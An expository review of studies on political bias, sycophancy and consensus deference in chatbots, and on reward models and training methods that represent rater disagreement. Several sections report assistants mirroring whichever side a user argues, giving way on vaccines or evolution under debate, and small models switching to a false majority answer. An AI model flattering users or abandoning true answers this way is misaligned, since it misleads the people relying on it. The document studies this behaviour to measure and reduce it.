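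People more often ask a chatbot to write something than to pick a side. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) studied such writing requests in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from Swedish online voting guides and added ten of their own. For each proposal, they gave six models 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a policy brief or a social media caption. Each task had three versions, one neutral, one asking for support and one asking for opposition, which made 148,302 requests in all.

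An AI classifier labelled each text by how far it supported or opposed the proposal. The table covers the neutral version and counts the proposals on which at least half of a model's texts received the same label.

| Model | Mostly supportive texts | Mostly neutral or balanced texts | No category reached half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 58 |
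| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 37 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 54 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 23 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 48 |

No model wrote mostly opposing texts about any proposal, probably in part because of how the requests were worded. One of the paper's examples of a neutral request is for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites support. A supportive text may show only that the model followed the instruction. GPT's balanced texts are fairly strong evidence of a habit of neutrality, because GPT wrote them even though some of the requests invited support. Models refused only 0.9% of the requests, so a study of refusals would have missed nearly all of this variation.

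Grok differed most from the other five chatbots on migration, crime and gender. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, it averaged −0.46 on a scale from −2 (opposed) to +2 (supportive), while the others averaged +0.83. Grok's score is the average of 12 supportive, 25 neutral and 37 opposing texts. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links the difference to Elon Musk's stated wish for the model to reflect his politics.

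The Social Democrats, a centre-left party, were closest to all six models, but no model's distances to the parties differed statistically significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The distances are hard to interpret because the voting guides recorded only strong or mild agreement or disagreement, so a party could not score zero. A model that always wrote neutral texts would score zero on every question and appear closest to the party with the most mild answers, whatever that party's politics. Bruinsma and colleagues had also not finished checking the classifier against human judgments.

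### Positions under argument

A single request can't show whether an assistant keeps its position when a user disagrees. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) held five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese with 13 assistants. The 38 topics included political values, philosophy, Brazil's economy and six matters of scientific consensus, such as vaccine safety and the shape of the Earth. For each topic, Claude Opus 4.6 played an undecided user, one who agreed with a claim and one who disagreed with it. In the direct conversations the user pressed the assistant for its opinion, and in the debates the user argued without asking for one.

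A second model then judged the assistant's last reply. If the assistant agreed with both the supporter and the opponent of a claim, the researchers counted this as mirroring the user. If it favoured the same side with at least two of the three users and never the opposite side, they counted it as holding a position. The table gives the share of topics for seven of the assistants.

| Assistant | Mirrored the user, direct | Mirrored the user, debate | Held a position, direct | Held a position, debate |
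|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% | 55% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% | 50% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 | 32% | 24% | 55% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% | 39% | 21% |
| Grok 4.2 | 45% | 63% | 45% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% | 32% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% | 21% | 3% |

Across all 13 assistants, the median mirroring rate rose from 50% in direct conversations to 79% in debates. Even in the direct conversations, none of the nine large assistants stayed neutral with all three users on more than about 5% of the topics. Sustained pressure seems to remove much of the neutrality that appears in single replies.

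When users asked directly about matters of scientific consensus, the nine large assistants almost always gave the accepted answer, whatever the user believed. This is evidence against the idea that preference training has made them relativists about facts or taught them to hedge on everything. In the debates, however, some assistants gave way to users who argued against vaccines, evolution or human-caused climate change.

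The debates may overstate how much the assistants yielded to users. Each condition had only one conversation, and the judge could have mistaken a polite concession ("you've built a strong argument") for agreement with the conclusion. The simulated users also presented facts and data, which can justify changing an answer, but that is unlikely to explain why the same assistant ended up on opposite sides of the same claim with different users.

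### Majorities in groups of agents

Consensus deference requires a majority, so mirroring a single user does not count. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) simulated groups of AI agents that rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100. The agents started with different opinions, saw one another's ratings and revised their own over several rounds. If a group ends in agreement, its members may have averaged their opinions, or they may all have moved towards an answer that the underlying model already tended to give.

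To separate these explanations, Yang started groups from different average opinions and compared where they ended. In Yang's model, the final average is

*m*\* = (1 − κ)*m*₀ + κ*p*,

where *m*₀ is the group's starting average, *p* is the answer the language model favours by itself, and κ is the strength of its pull, from 0 to 1. The **slope** is the change in the final average for each one-point change in the starting average, and it equals 1 − κ. The **bias** is how far the group moved from its starting average, *m*\* − *m*₀, which equals κ(*p* − *m*₀).

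Suppose a group's average agreement with the claim that the Earth is flat starts at 60, and the language model's own answer is 0. If the agents only average their opinions, they end at 60, with a slope of 1 and a bias of 0. If κ is 0.5, they end at 30, with a slope of 0.5 and a bias of −30. If the model's own answer alone determines the result, they end at 0 wherever they started.

The table shows the bias of four models. The debatable claims were about remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food.

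| Model | Four debatable claims | Vaccines are harmful | The Earth is flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.0 to +1.5 | −28.3 | −46.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 to +0.6 | −26.6 | −46.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.2 to +1.0 | −6.5 | −18.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.3 to 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

All four models averaged opinions on the debatable claims. On the settled claims, Claude and GPT moved strongly towards the truth and DeepSeek moved less, while Gemini's groups stayed where they had started. Yang calls the pull towards the model's own answer an "artifact" because the agreement did not come from the group, but this pull made answers on the settled claims more accurate.

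Zero is the lowest possible rating, so the limits of the scale could have distorted the results for false claims. Yang therefore added numerical facts with answers inside the scale, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (about 71). Claude and GPT agents moved towards the right figure whether they started at 15 or 90, with slopes of 0.07 and 0.10. DeepSeek and Gemini groups kept whatever average they were given, with slopes of 1.01.

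Two other results make it less certain that this is deference to consensus. When Yang replaced another agent's opinion with an impersonal number, the number had about as much influence, so the models may have been responding to any number in the prompt rather than giving special weight to what others think. The format also mattered. When agents exchanged written arguments, Claude and GPT groups converged, while DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups stayed far apart. Gemini averaged everything only when its agents exchanged ratings.

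In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested whether models defer to a unanimous majority on facts that take two steps to work out. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located, a model has to identify the country as Spain and then recall that its capital is Madrid. They kept only questions the model had first answered correctly on its own. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again.

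Qwen3.5-4B switched to the peers' answer 8% of the time, Gemma-4-E4B 25%, Qwen3.6-27B 39% and Llama-3.1-8B 90%. The peers offered no evidence beyond their answer, so these switches fit the strong sense of consensus deference. The rates differed too much between models to be explained entirely by the weight a careful reasoner might give to three peers.

Ni and Zou then looked for the unstated middle step, Spain in this example, in the activations of models that had given in. They used a method that translates activations into words the model is close to producing. In Qwen3.5-4B, the correct middle step appeared among the top 100 candidates 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated control. The difference was 24 points in Gemma, 22 in the larger Qwen model and 3 in Llama. Hiding the model's first answer raised the difference in Llama to 25 points. It also raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-4B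 gave in from 8% to 89%.

A model can therefore state the majority's answer while still representing a premise that leads to a different answer of its own. Ni and Zou stress that such a representation is not a belief. Their models were also fairly small, and the peers were simulated, unlike the human raters whose judgments shape a model in training. A model might defer to peers in its prompt without having learned its raters' majority view, or might have learned that view without deferring to peers.

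### Direct tests of relativism

Researchers have very rarely asked models whether a claim can be true independently of what people think. The closest study is *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, in which Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) put 42 questions about reality, knowledge and human nature to eight models. One was whether fundamental truths can hold for everyone or whether "what counts as true depends on perspective, culture, or framework". Another was whether there are objective moral truths or whether moral standards are cultural constructions that cannot be judged by any external standard.

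Several models endorsed relative truth more often after the researchers added a 171-word prompt about mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and care, so a short prompt can make a model sound more relativist without any change to its training. The survey's question about truth combines ethics, meaning and the nature of reality, which leaves no suitable option for someone who thinks morals vary between cultures but physics does not. The researchers compared one Llama model before and after tuning, but only with a different questionnaire, on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. This comparison can't show whether tuning makes models more relativist.

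Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes how the philosopher David Freeborn gave AI models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers. The models often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* reports an informal test of five older models, one of which chose the correspondence theory of truth, the view that a statement is true if it matches the facts. That is a non-relativist answer, but the prompt asked how the model would respond "if" it had opinions, which encourages role-play.

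An even smaller test suggests the opposite, at least for morality. The software company Opper polled five models on the question *is ethics objective?*, and four answered no. Claude Opus 4.8 answered yes, with the argument that "disagreement alone does not prove subjectivity". A "no" is weak evidence of relativism, because there are other reasons to reject objective ethics, such as the view that moral statements express feelings and are neither true nor false.

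When a model calls a claim contested, none of these tests includes a follow-up question about whether one side could be right regardless of what anyone thinks.

### Findings by kind of question

Policy questions often mix facts with values, so the table groups them with questions of value.

| Kind of question | Behaviour found | Models tested | What it shows about the three claims |
|---|---|---|---|
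| Settled fact | Mostly the accepted answer when users asked directly, but some models gave way to arguments or false majorities | Nine large assistants in Nogueira and colleagues, five models in Yang, four smaller ones in Ni and Zou | Counts against relativism about facts and against hedging on everything; supports consensus deference in some models |
| Open empirical question | Groups of agents averaged their ratings | Four models in Yang | May be consensus deference, but impersonal numbers had a similar effect; hedging and relativism untested |
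| Ambiguous question | No test of questions with two factual readings | None | No evidence on any of the claims |
| Policy or question of value | Some models gave no verdict, some followed the user and some pushed a position; positions were stronger on moral dilemmas | Six models in Pradhan and colleagues, six in Bruinsma and colleagues, nine in Triedman and Shmatikov | Neutrality is common in some models but not general; a missing verdict is not evidence of relativism |
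| Whether truth or morality is relative | Answers varied between models and shifted with the prompt | Eight models in Lopez-Sola and colleagues, five in the poll by Opper | No good evidence of a stable relativist stance |

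## Jury learning and distributional reward models

Developers can build models that predict how raters will disagree, instead of merging the raters' judgments before training. Jury learning predicts each rater's judgment and lets developers choose whose judgments count. A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Both methods keep information that a merged label discards, but developers must still decide how to turn the predicted disagreement back into a reward, and how a chatbot should answer a contested question depends on that decision.

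### How a simulated jury reaches a verdict

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used a five-step method to classify online comments as toxic or not. Their dataset contained 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters. Five raters scored each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). If a rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

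1. Predict how every rater in the dataset would rate a new comment. The model combines a language model, which processes the comment, with the kind of recommender system that predicts how a viewer will rate a film. It learns from each rater's past ratings and from those of people in the same demographic groups.
2. Specify who sits on the jury. A moderator might give six of twelve seats to women, or reserve four for Black raters.
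3. Draw 100 juries at random from the raters who fit the description, and average the predicted ratings within each jury.
4. Take the median of the 100 averages as the verdict, so that a few unusual juries cannot decide it.
5. Inspect the dissent. The interface shows how each juror voted and how often other juries with the same make-up would have disagreed. It also finds the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

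Suppose the model predicts that men will rate a comment 0.6 on average and women will rate it 2.0. A jury of nine men and three women averages 0.95, below the toxicity threshold of 1, so the comment counts as acceptable. Replacing one man with a woman raises the average to 1.07, and the comment counts as toxic, although the predicted ratings for men and women have not changed.

On new comments, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, was off by 0.90. A version given only the raters' demographic groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling individuals. The standard classifier also fitted some groups much worse than others, with an error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Jury learning reduced those errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

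The researchers then asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's raters. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on more divisive comments. However, some of the reversals may have come from the jury model's better predictions rather than the choice of jurors. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed to compare each jury with one that matched the dataset's raters, using the same model for both.

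Gordon and colleagues claim that the procedure is explicit, not that its outcomes are fair, and they warn that a moderator who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. An explicit procedure doesn't guarantee true verdicts either. If a developer filled a jury with twelve people who deny that smoking causes lung cancer, their unanimous verdict would be false. But choosing jurors for their knowledge can make a verdict more reliable. When doctors disagree about a scan, for example, a developer might give more seats to those with relevant training.

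The paper did not train a chatbot on the verdicts. If developers did, each comparison would still have one winner, so the chatbot would probably state the chosen jury's majority view as fact. This would be consensus deference in the weak sense, except that developers would know whose consensus it was. They could also see the dissent, but users would see it only if developers trained the chatbot to report it.

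### Too few labels per rater

Jury learning requires a record of who gave each label, but most raters label few items, and many in the toxicity dataset had judged only 20 comments. Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful models of raters handle this with "partial pooling", in which predictions for one person draw partly on other people's labels. Jury learning does this by representing each rater as a point in a shared space. Later models use the same approach to predict the full distribution of labels within a demographic subgroup, or to generate a small set of adjustments to a language model for each rater.

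Partial pooling can also hide the dissent that these methods are meant to preserve. Suppose a rater has given five political comments an average of 3, while similar raters average 1. A model that weights the two averages equally will predict 2. That is sensible if the five ratings were a fluke, but it misrepresents someone who sees the comments differently. The risk is greatest for small groups, such as the 54 conservative Hispanic men in the test data. Demographic information does not reliably make up for the lack of data.

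Gârbacea proposes that models learn each user's own preferences, which would amount to a jury of one. A chatbot trained this way could become more sycophantic. She acknowledges the danger of filter bubbles and proposes limits on personalisation.

### A spread of scores instead of one number

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which doesn't require raters' identities, after proving that ordinary pooled scores amount to a Borda count. They built two versions. The mean-and-variance version predicts a bell curve of scores for each answer, with a mean μ and a spread (standard deviation) σ. The categorical version predicts the probability of each score in a fixed, evenly spaced set, so it can represent raters who either love or hate an answer.

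When a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b*, the mean-and-variance version adds the loss

−log Φ((μ(*a*) − μ(*b*)) / √(σ(*a*)² + σ(*b*)²)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, here the chance that a score drawn from *a*'s curve is higher than one drawn from *b*'s. If *a*'s mean is one point higher, that chance is 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. The categorical version calculates the same kind of probability by adding up the probabilities of every combination in which *a* has the higher score, plus half the probability of a tie.

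To measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves, the researchers calculate

*r*² = Var[μ] / (Var[μ] + E[σ²]),

where Var[μ] is how much the mean scores vary between answers and E[σ²] is the average variance within an answer. A value of 1 means that the answers account for all the variation. A low value means that something outside the data, such as who the rater was, accounts for much of it.

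They tested the measure on Anthropic's preference data. Raters had judged half the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, but the models received no information about which instruction applied.

| Training data | *r*², mean-and-variance | *r*², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0.77 | 0.53 |
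| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, *r*² was lowest for the combined data, so the measure detected a conflict the researchers already knew about. But the two versions gave very different values for the same data. The measure is therefore better for comparing datasets than for stating how much raters disagree in absolute terms.

### Disagreement and ignorance

A wide predicted spread could mean that raters differ in ways nobody recorded, or that the model has seen too little data. If 1,000 raters split evenly between scores of 1 and 5, asking more people will not narrow the spread. If only two people have rated the answer, one giving it 1 and the other 5, nobody knows yet whether the population is divided. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed their method to capture differences between judgments that would remain even with unlimited data.

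A model's predicted spread can mix its own ignorance with conflicts of values. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, built a reward model that turns random noise into a possible score in small steps, as image generators do with pictures. Repeating this 32 times produces a distribution of scores that can take any shape. They tested the model by having it pick the best of several solutions to maths problems. When they discarded the 30% of choices where the top two solutions' distributions were hardest to tell apart, accuracy on the rest was 57%, up from 51% on the full set. Maths problems have right answers, so much of that spread probably came from the model's ignorance rather than a conflict of values.

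Comparisons alone also leave the size of the spread uncertain. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The two variances affect a single comparison only through their sum, so if raters split over an assertion and a hedge, that comparison cannot show which of the two is divisive.

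The researchers' solution is to add two labels for each answer, one for whether its quality passes a low threshold and one for whether it passes a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of raters would place an answer above the low threshold and 50% above the high one, the bell curve must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is 2. The two answers are equally good on average, but the second divides raters more. But in the experiments, the extra labels came from another reward model or from AI judges, so the predicted spreads may partly reflect how those systems score answers.

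### Recognising divided raters

Zhang and colleagues tested whether distributional reward models could identify pairs of answers on which human raters strongly disagreed. Their mean-and-variance model uses more of the raters' judgments than the original method. It treats a difference of less than half a point between two scores as a tie, a difference of up to 1.5 points as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training matches these predictions to the share of raters who gave each verdict. A separate classification model predicts the share of raters who would give an answer each score from 1 to 5, and flags the answer as divisive if it predicts many 1s and many 5s.

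The table shows how often each model picked the answer that raters preferred, and how well it detected disagreement. The detection score is the chance that a model ranks a random pair of answers that raters disagreed on as more divisive than a random pair they agreed on, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
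|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 66% | 0.46 | 68% | 0.48 |
| Single score, all labels | 65% | 0.44 | 68% | 0.49 |
| Original mean-and-variance method | 53% | 0.55 | 57% | 0.57 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model | 66% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.58 |
| Zhang and colleagues' classification model | Not tested | Not tested | 66% | 0.65 |

The best distributional model improved detection by 0.16 on each dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy. But a score of 0.65 means the model still ranks a divided pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues' model was similarly imperfect at detecting disagreement. It predicted several separate clusters of scores for 63% of the answers that people had rated both low and high for helpfulness, but also for 38% of the answers whose ratings were at most a point apart.

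Detecting disagreement doesn't give a model a stance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could remove comparisons that divide raters from training or treat them specially. If developers remove them, the model's stance on contested questions must come from elsewhere, such as the example answers it imitated earlier or a written rule.

The researchers also used their classification model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test in which an AI judge scores answers to real users' requests. Eight of these prompts were ambiguous. For six of the eight, at least one chatbot asked the user what they meant, and in five of those six cases the judge marked that reply down. A developer who relied on such a judge would discourage a reasonable response to an ambiguous prompt.

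### A smaller lead for disputed answers

Disagreement can also affect training without a distributional model. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, kept one score per answer but changed how far apart training pushes the scores. They had Llama 3 70B judge each pair ten times and used the votes to estimate how much people would disagree. If *k* of *n* votes favour one answer, the margin is

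*m* = |*k* − *n*/2| / (*n*/2).

A unanimous vote gives a margin *m* of 1, an 8–2 vote gives 0.6 and a 5–5 vote gives 0. The training loss becomes −log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser) − *m*), so the winner needs a bigger lead in reward when the vote is more one-sided.

On 106 test prompts with several acceptable answers, the method raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and human preferences from 0.57 to 0.63. On 44 prompts with a single correct answer, the correlation stayed at 0.80. This is modest evidence that the method helps where people disagree. However, the "human preferences" were three people's estimates of how ten people would vote. The training votes also came from one AI model, and AI models are poor at predicting human disagreement.

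A smaller lead does not necessarily make a chatbot more balanced, because optimisation can still magnify that lead. The method would noticeably soften a chatbot's stance only if optimisation were weak or the lead almost disappeared.

### What penalising spread does to a hedge

Once a reward model predicts a spread, developers have to decide whether the spread should affect the reward. If they use only the mean, the answer with the highest mean wins, however divisive it is. If two means are almost equal, a small error in the scores can determine which answer wins, and optimisation will magnify that error. Developers can instead subtract a penalty for spread, which favours answers that nobody strongly dislikes.

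Consider again two equal camps of raters who value their own camp's answer at 2 and the opposing answer at −2. Each assertion has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Suppose everyone gives the hedge the same value, *h*, so it has no spread. If developers subtract λ standard deviations from each mean, the hedge wins when

*h* > (*own* + *opp*)/2 − λ(*own* − *opp*)/2.

With λ = 0, this is the earlier condition that raters must value the hedge above the midpoint. With any penalty, a lower value is enough. Wang and colleagues used λ = 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the value it would exceed 99% of the time, which is a much harsher penalty, equivalent to λ = 2.33 for a bell curve.

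| Value that every rater gives the hedge | Mean only | λ = 0.4 | λ = 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hedge wins | Hedge wins | Hedge wins |
| −0.5 | Assertions win | Hedge wins | Hedge wins |
| −3 | Assertions win | Assertions win | Hedge wins |

In the bottom row, the penalty for disagreement is so harsh that the hedge wins even though every rater likes it less than the answer they oppose. It wins because the raters all agree on how bad it is.

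This calculation is an inference about hedging that none of these studies tested. The closest evidence comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They compared the scores of a harmful answer and a safe one, which was typically a refusal. When they used the mean, the categorical model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 32% of the prompts. The harsh penalty reduced this to 13% without changing the model's accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts. The penalty therefore shifted the scores towards less divisive refusals, but refusing a dangerous request differs from hedging on a contested claim.

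Other tests show that a penalty can improve the choice of answers, but they don't measure whether those answers contain more caveats. Fang and colleagues found that scoring each answer by a lower point on its bell curve selected answers that a separate reward model rated more highly. Wang and colleagues used their penalty to choose among 32 answers to questions with checkable solutions, and accuracy rose only from 57.6% to 57.8%. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies a discount during reinforcement learning, reducing rewards where annotations vary.

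Penalising spread won't always favour a hedge. If some raters find the hedge thoughtful and others find it evasive, its ratings will vary widely too. Most raters should agree that a plain "yes" is the best answer to whether smoking causes lung cancer, so the penalty would give a needless caveat little advantage. The danger is greater when a settled fact has become political. If raters split over whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US presidential election, ratings of the true answer would vary widely, and a penalty could favour an evasive reply.

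### Mistakes and conflicts of values

A wide spread of ratings looks the same whether some raters missed a factual error or all of them understood the answer and held different values. Xu and Jurgens add confusion and fatigue to the possible causes. Wang and colleagues report that in HelpSteer2, 24.3% of answers received both low and high ratings for helpfulness, and 24.2% did for correctness. Polarised ratings are therefore not a reliable sign that a question has no right answer.

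Developers can narrow down why raters disagree by asking them to judge accuracy separately from tone and other qualities, as Coyne recommends. They would then check a reliable source when raters disagree widely about accuracy. But the predicted spread may be a weak guide to where those checks are needed. For correctness ratings, the diffusion model did slightly worse on two of three measures than a baseline that gave every answer the dataset's overall spread.

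Jury learning adds a clue by showing who dissents. If pharmacists reject an answer about a medication dose that other raters accept, they have probably noticed a mistake. But a split between groups does not prove that the dispute is about values, since people can also divide along party lines over a fact. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the answers for which their method predicts a wide spread of scores. If a check then shows that one answer is false, developers have good reason to discard the votes that called it accurate, even if those votes are the majority. They would need a different reason to overrule raters on a question of value.

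## Training models to represent disagreement in their answers

A reward model can predict disagreement among raters, as in jury learning, but developers still have to decide what a chatbot should tell users about that disagreement. The chatbot could describe several views, argue for the one the user requests, or give different answers in different conversations. Some researchers have trained models directly for these behaviours, and others have used several perspectives to choose a single verdict.

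### Three ways to represent disagreement

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three aims for a model that serves people with different views:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model's answer covers all the reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully adopts a particular view, value or group's perspective on request.
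- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do.

The aims have different consequences for questions of value than for questions of settled fact. Suppose 60% of a population think the death penalty is just, and 20% believe that childhood vaccines cause autism, which research has shown to be false.

| Aim | Is the death penalty just? | Do childhood vaccines cause autism? |
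|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out the main arguments on each side | Says no, unless the developer counts the minority's belief as reasonable |
| Steerable | Argues for abolition if the user asks for an abolitionist's view | Presents the believers' case if the user asks for it |
| Distributional | Says yes in 60% of conversations and no in 40% | Wrongly says yes in 20% of conversations |

Matching frequencies makes sense when a model stands in for a population, such as when predicting survey results. But if about 20% of people hold a false belief about vaccines, a model that matches frequencies in ordinary conversation would give one user in five that falsehood. It could instead answer that about 20% of people hold the belief and that it is false, which reports the disagreement accurately. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributional model will repeat harmful opinions if they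 are common, and suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers.

Developers then have to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A false belief could therefore qualify just by being popular. They intend Overton pluralism for questions without an established correct answer, but someone still has to judge that the vaccine question has one. A wrong judgment produces false balance, a risk they acknowledge. One remedy they suggest is to state how much support or certainty each view has, although current models do this poorly.

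Steerable pluralism is less likely to mislead the user, because the user knows that the model is presenting a requested view. But if the model adopts the user's view without being asked, it is being sycophantic.

### Rewarding coverage of many views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to cover many views without being instructed to. They started with a collection of social situations, each with relevant perspectives that an AI model had written and people had reviewed. They removed near-duplicates and added perspectives until each situation had at least five.

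1. The model learns to imitate answers that list perspectives, each introduced with the words "In the perspective of", and then summarise them.
2. It writes several answers to each new prompt.
3. A program compares the meaning of the listed perspectives with the reference ones and pairs them off, so that no reference counts twice.
4. Each answer earns up to 1.5 points for the share of references it covers, up to 0.3 for avoiding repetition and up to 0.2 for following the format.
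5. Training makes answers that score above the average for their prompt more likely.

The researchers measured how strongly each model's answers implied the reference perspectives, on a scale from 0 to 100. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 21 with an ordinary prompt and 27 when told to cover many views. After training, it scored 47 without that instruction. The much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39 with the instruction. On a separate benchmark of social and political questions, the trained model scored higher than its prompted version but slightly lower than GPT-5.4 (0.428 against 0.441).

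The reward for avoiding repetition proved necessary. Without it, the model's answers kept getting longer during training but covered no more views.

The reward doesn't depend on whether a perspective is true. An AI judge rated the answers for factuality, but the main score averages this with helpfulness, clarity, depth and engagement. The training data also contained no situation with a single right answer. An answer that states one view can match at most a fifth of the references, so training discourages such answers on every prompt. This could teach a model to list perspectives even on a settled question, such as whether vaccines cause autism. The tests covered social situations and contested opinions, so they don't show whether this happens.

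### Matching a population's answers

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small Meta model, to give each answer option a probability equal to the share of survey respondents who chose it. Jo used about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from the US surveys that Santurkar and colleagues had compiled.

Jo measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how much probability must move between options, and how far, to turn the model's distribution into the public's. On questions the model wasn't trained on, the average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Flattening the original model's probabilities by the same factor on every question reduced the distance to 0.17, so about half of the improvement may come from making the model less sure of any one option rather than from teaching it what people think.

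Training on one topic improved the match on nearly all the others, especially related ones. For example, training on questions about politics helped with questions about trust in institutions.

This kind of training could also make a model's answers to factual questions less certain. Jo tested the survey-trained model on general-knowledge questions that each had one correct answer. On almost all of the 15 topics reported, the model spread its probability more widely across the answers than before and chose the correct one less often. Jo suspects that training on answer letters interfered with the model's performance on another multiple-choice test.

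A second experiment supports that explanation. Jo trained the same model on questions from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the most common replies of 100 people. The model wrote short answers instead of choosing letters. It matched the public's replies somewhat better, and it became more confident and more accurate on the general-knowledge test. Learning the spread of people's answers therefore doesn't necessarily weaken a model's knowledge of facts. But the training also made the model stop before the punchline of its jokes and cut off about a third of its stories.

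Jo saw no difference between the survey-trained model and the original in free conversation, even when asking them for opinions on the death penalty and universal healthcare. A model can apparently learn to reproduce survey percentages without changing how it discusses the same subjects. This finding comes from one small model and a few questions, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that matches surveys better has changed its epistemic stance.

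Few studies address Overton pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works and found 29 that specified both one of the three aims and whose views counted. These gave 38 entries, because some works fitted more than one category. Only four entries concerned Overton pluralism, compared with 16 for steerable and 18 for distributional pluralism. All four, including the study by Fu and colleagues, used a general population as the standard, and none checked coverage separately for particular countries or social groups, so little is known about whose views Overton-pluralistic answers leave out.

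Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring both an answer's coverage, the share of people's views that it includes, and its validity, the share of its views that people support. A popular false belief would therefore count as valid. They also show how a good overall match can hide errors. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size answer yes to a question. A model that swaps the two groups' answers would still match the overall figure of 50%.

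### Equal approval from opposing sides

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes that the best answer on a controversial topic is the one with "maximum equal approval", meaning that as many people as possible on each side approve of it, at equal rates. People can approve of an answer without agreeing with it, as long as they say it fairly represents their view among others.

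Suppose 80% of one side and 40% of the other approve of the first answer, 65% of each side approve of the second, and 50% of each side approve of the third. The rule first eliminates any answer if another does better with one side and at least as well with the other, which removes the third. It then picks the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides, which is the second.

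*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with 7,434 people in the United States. The researchers chose 20 policy issues that depend on values, such as abortion and gun control. For each issue, they adapted ten questions, some neutral and some politically charged, from Reddit posts. Five models answered every question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

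Each participant gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
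| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 |

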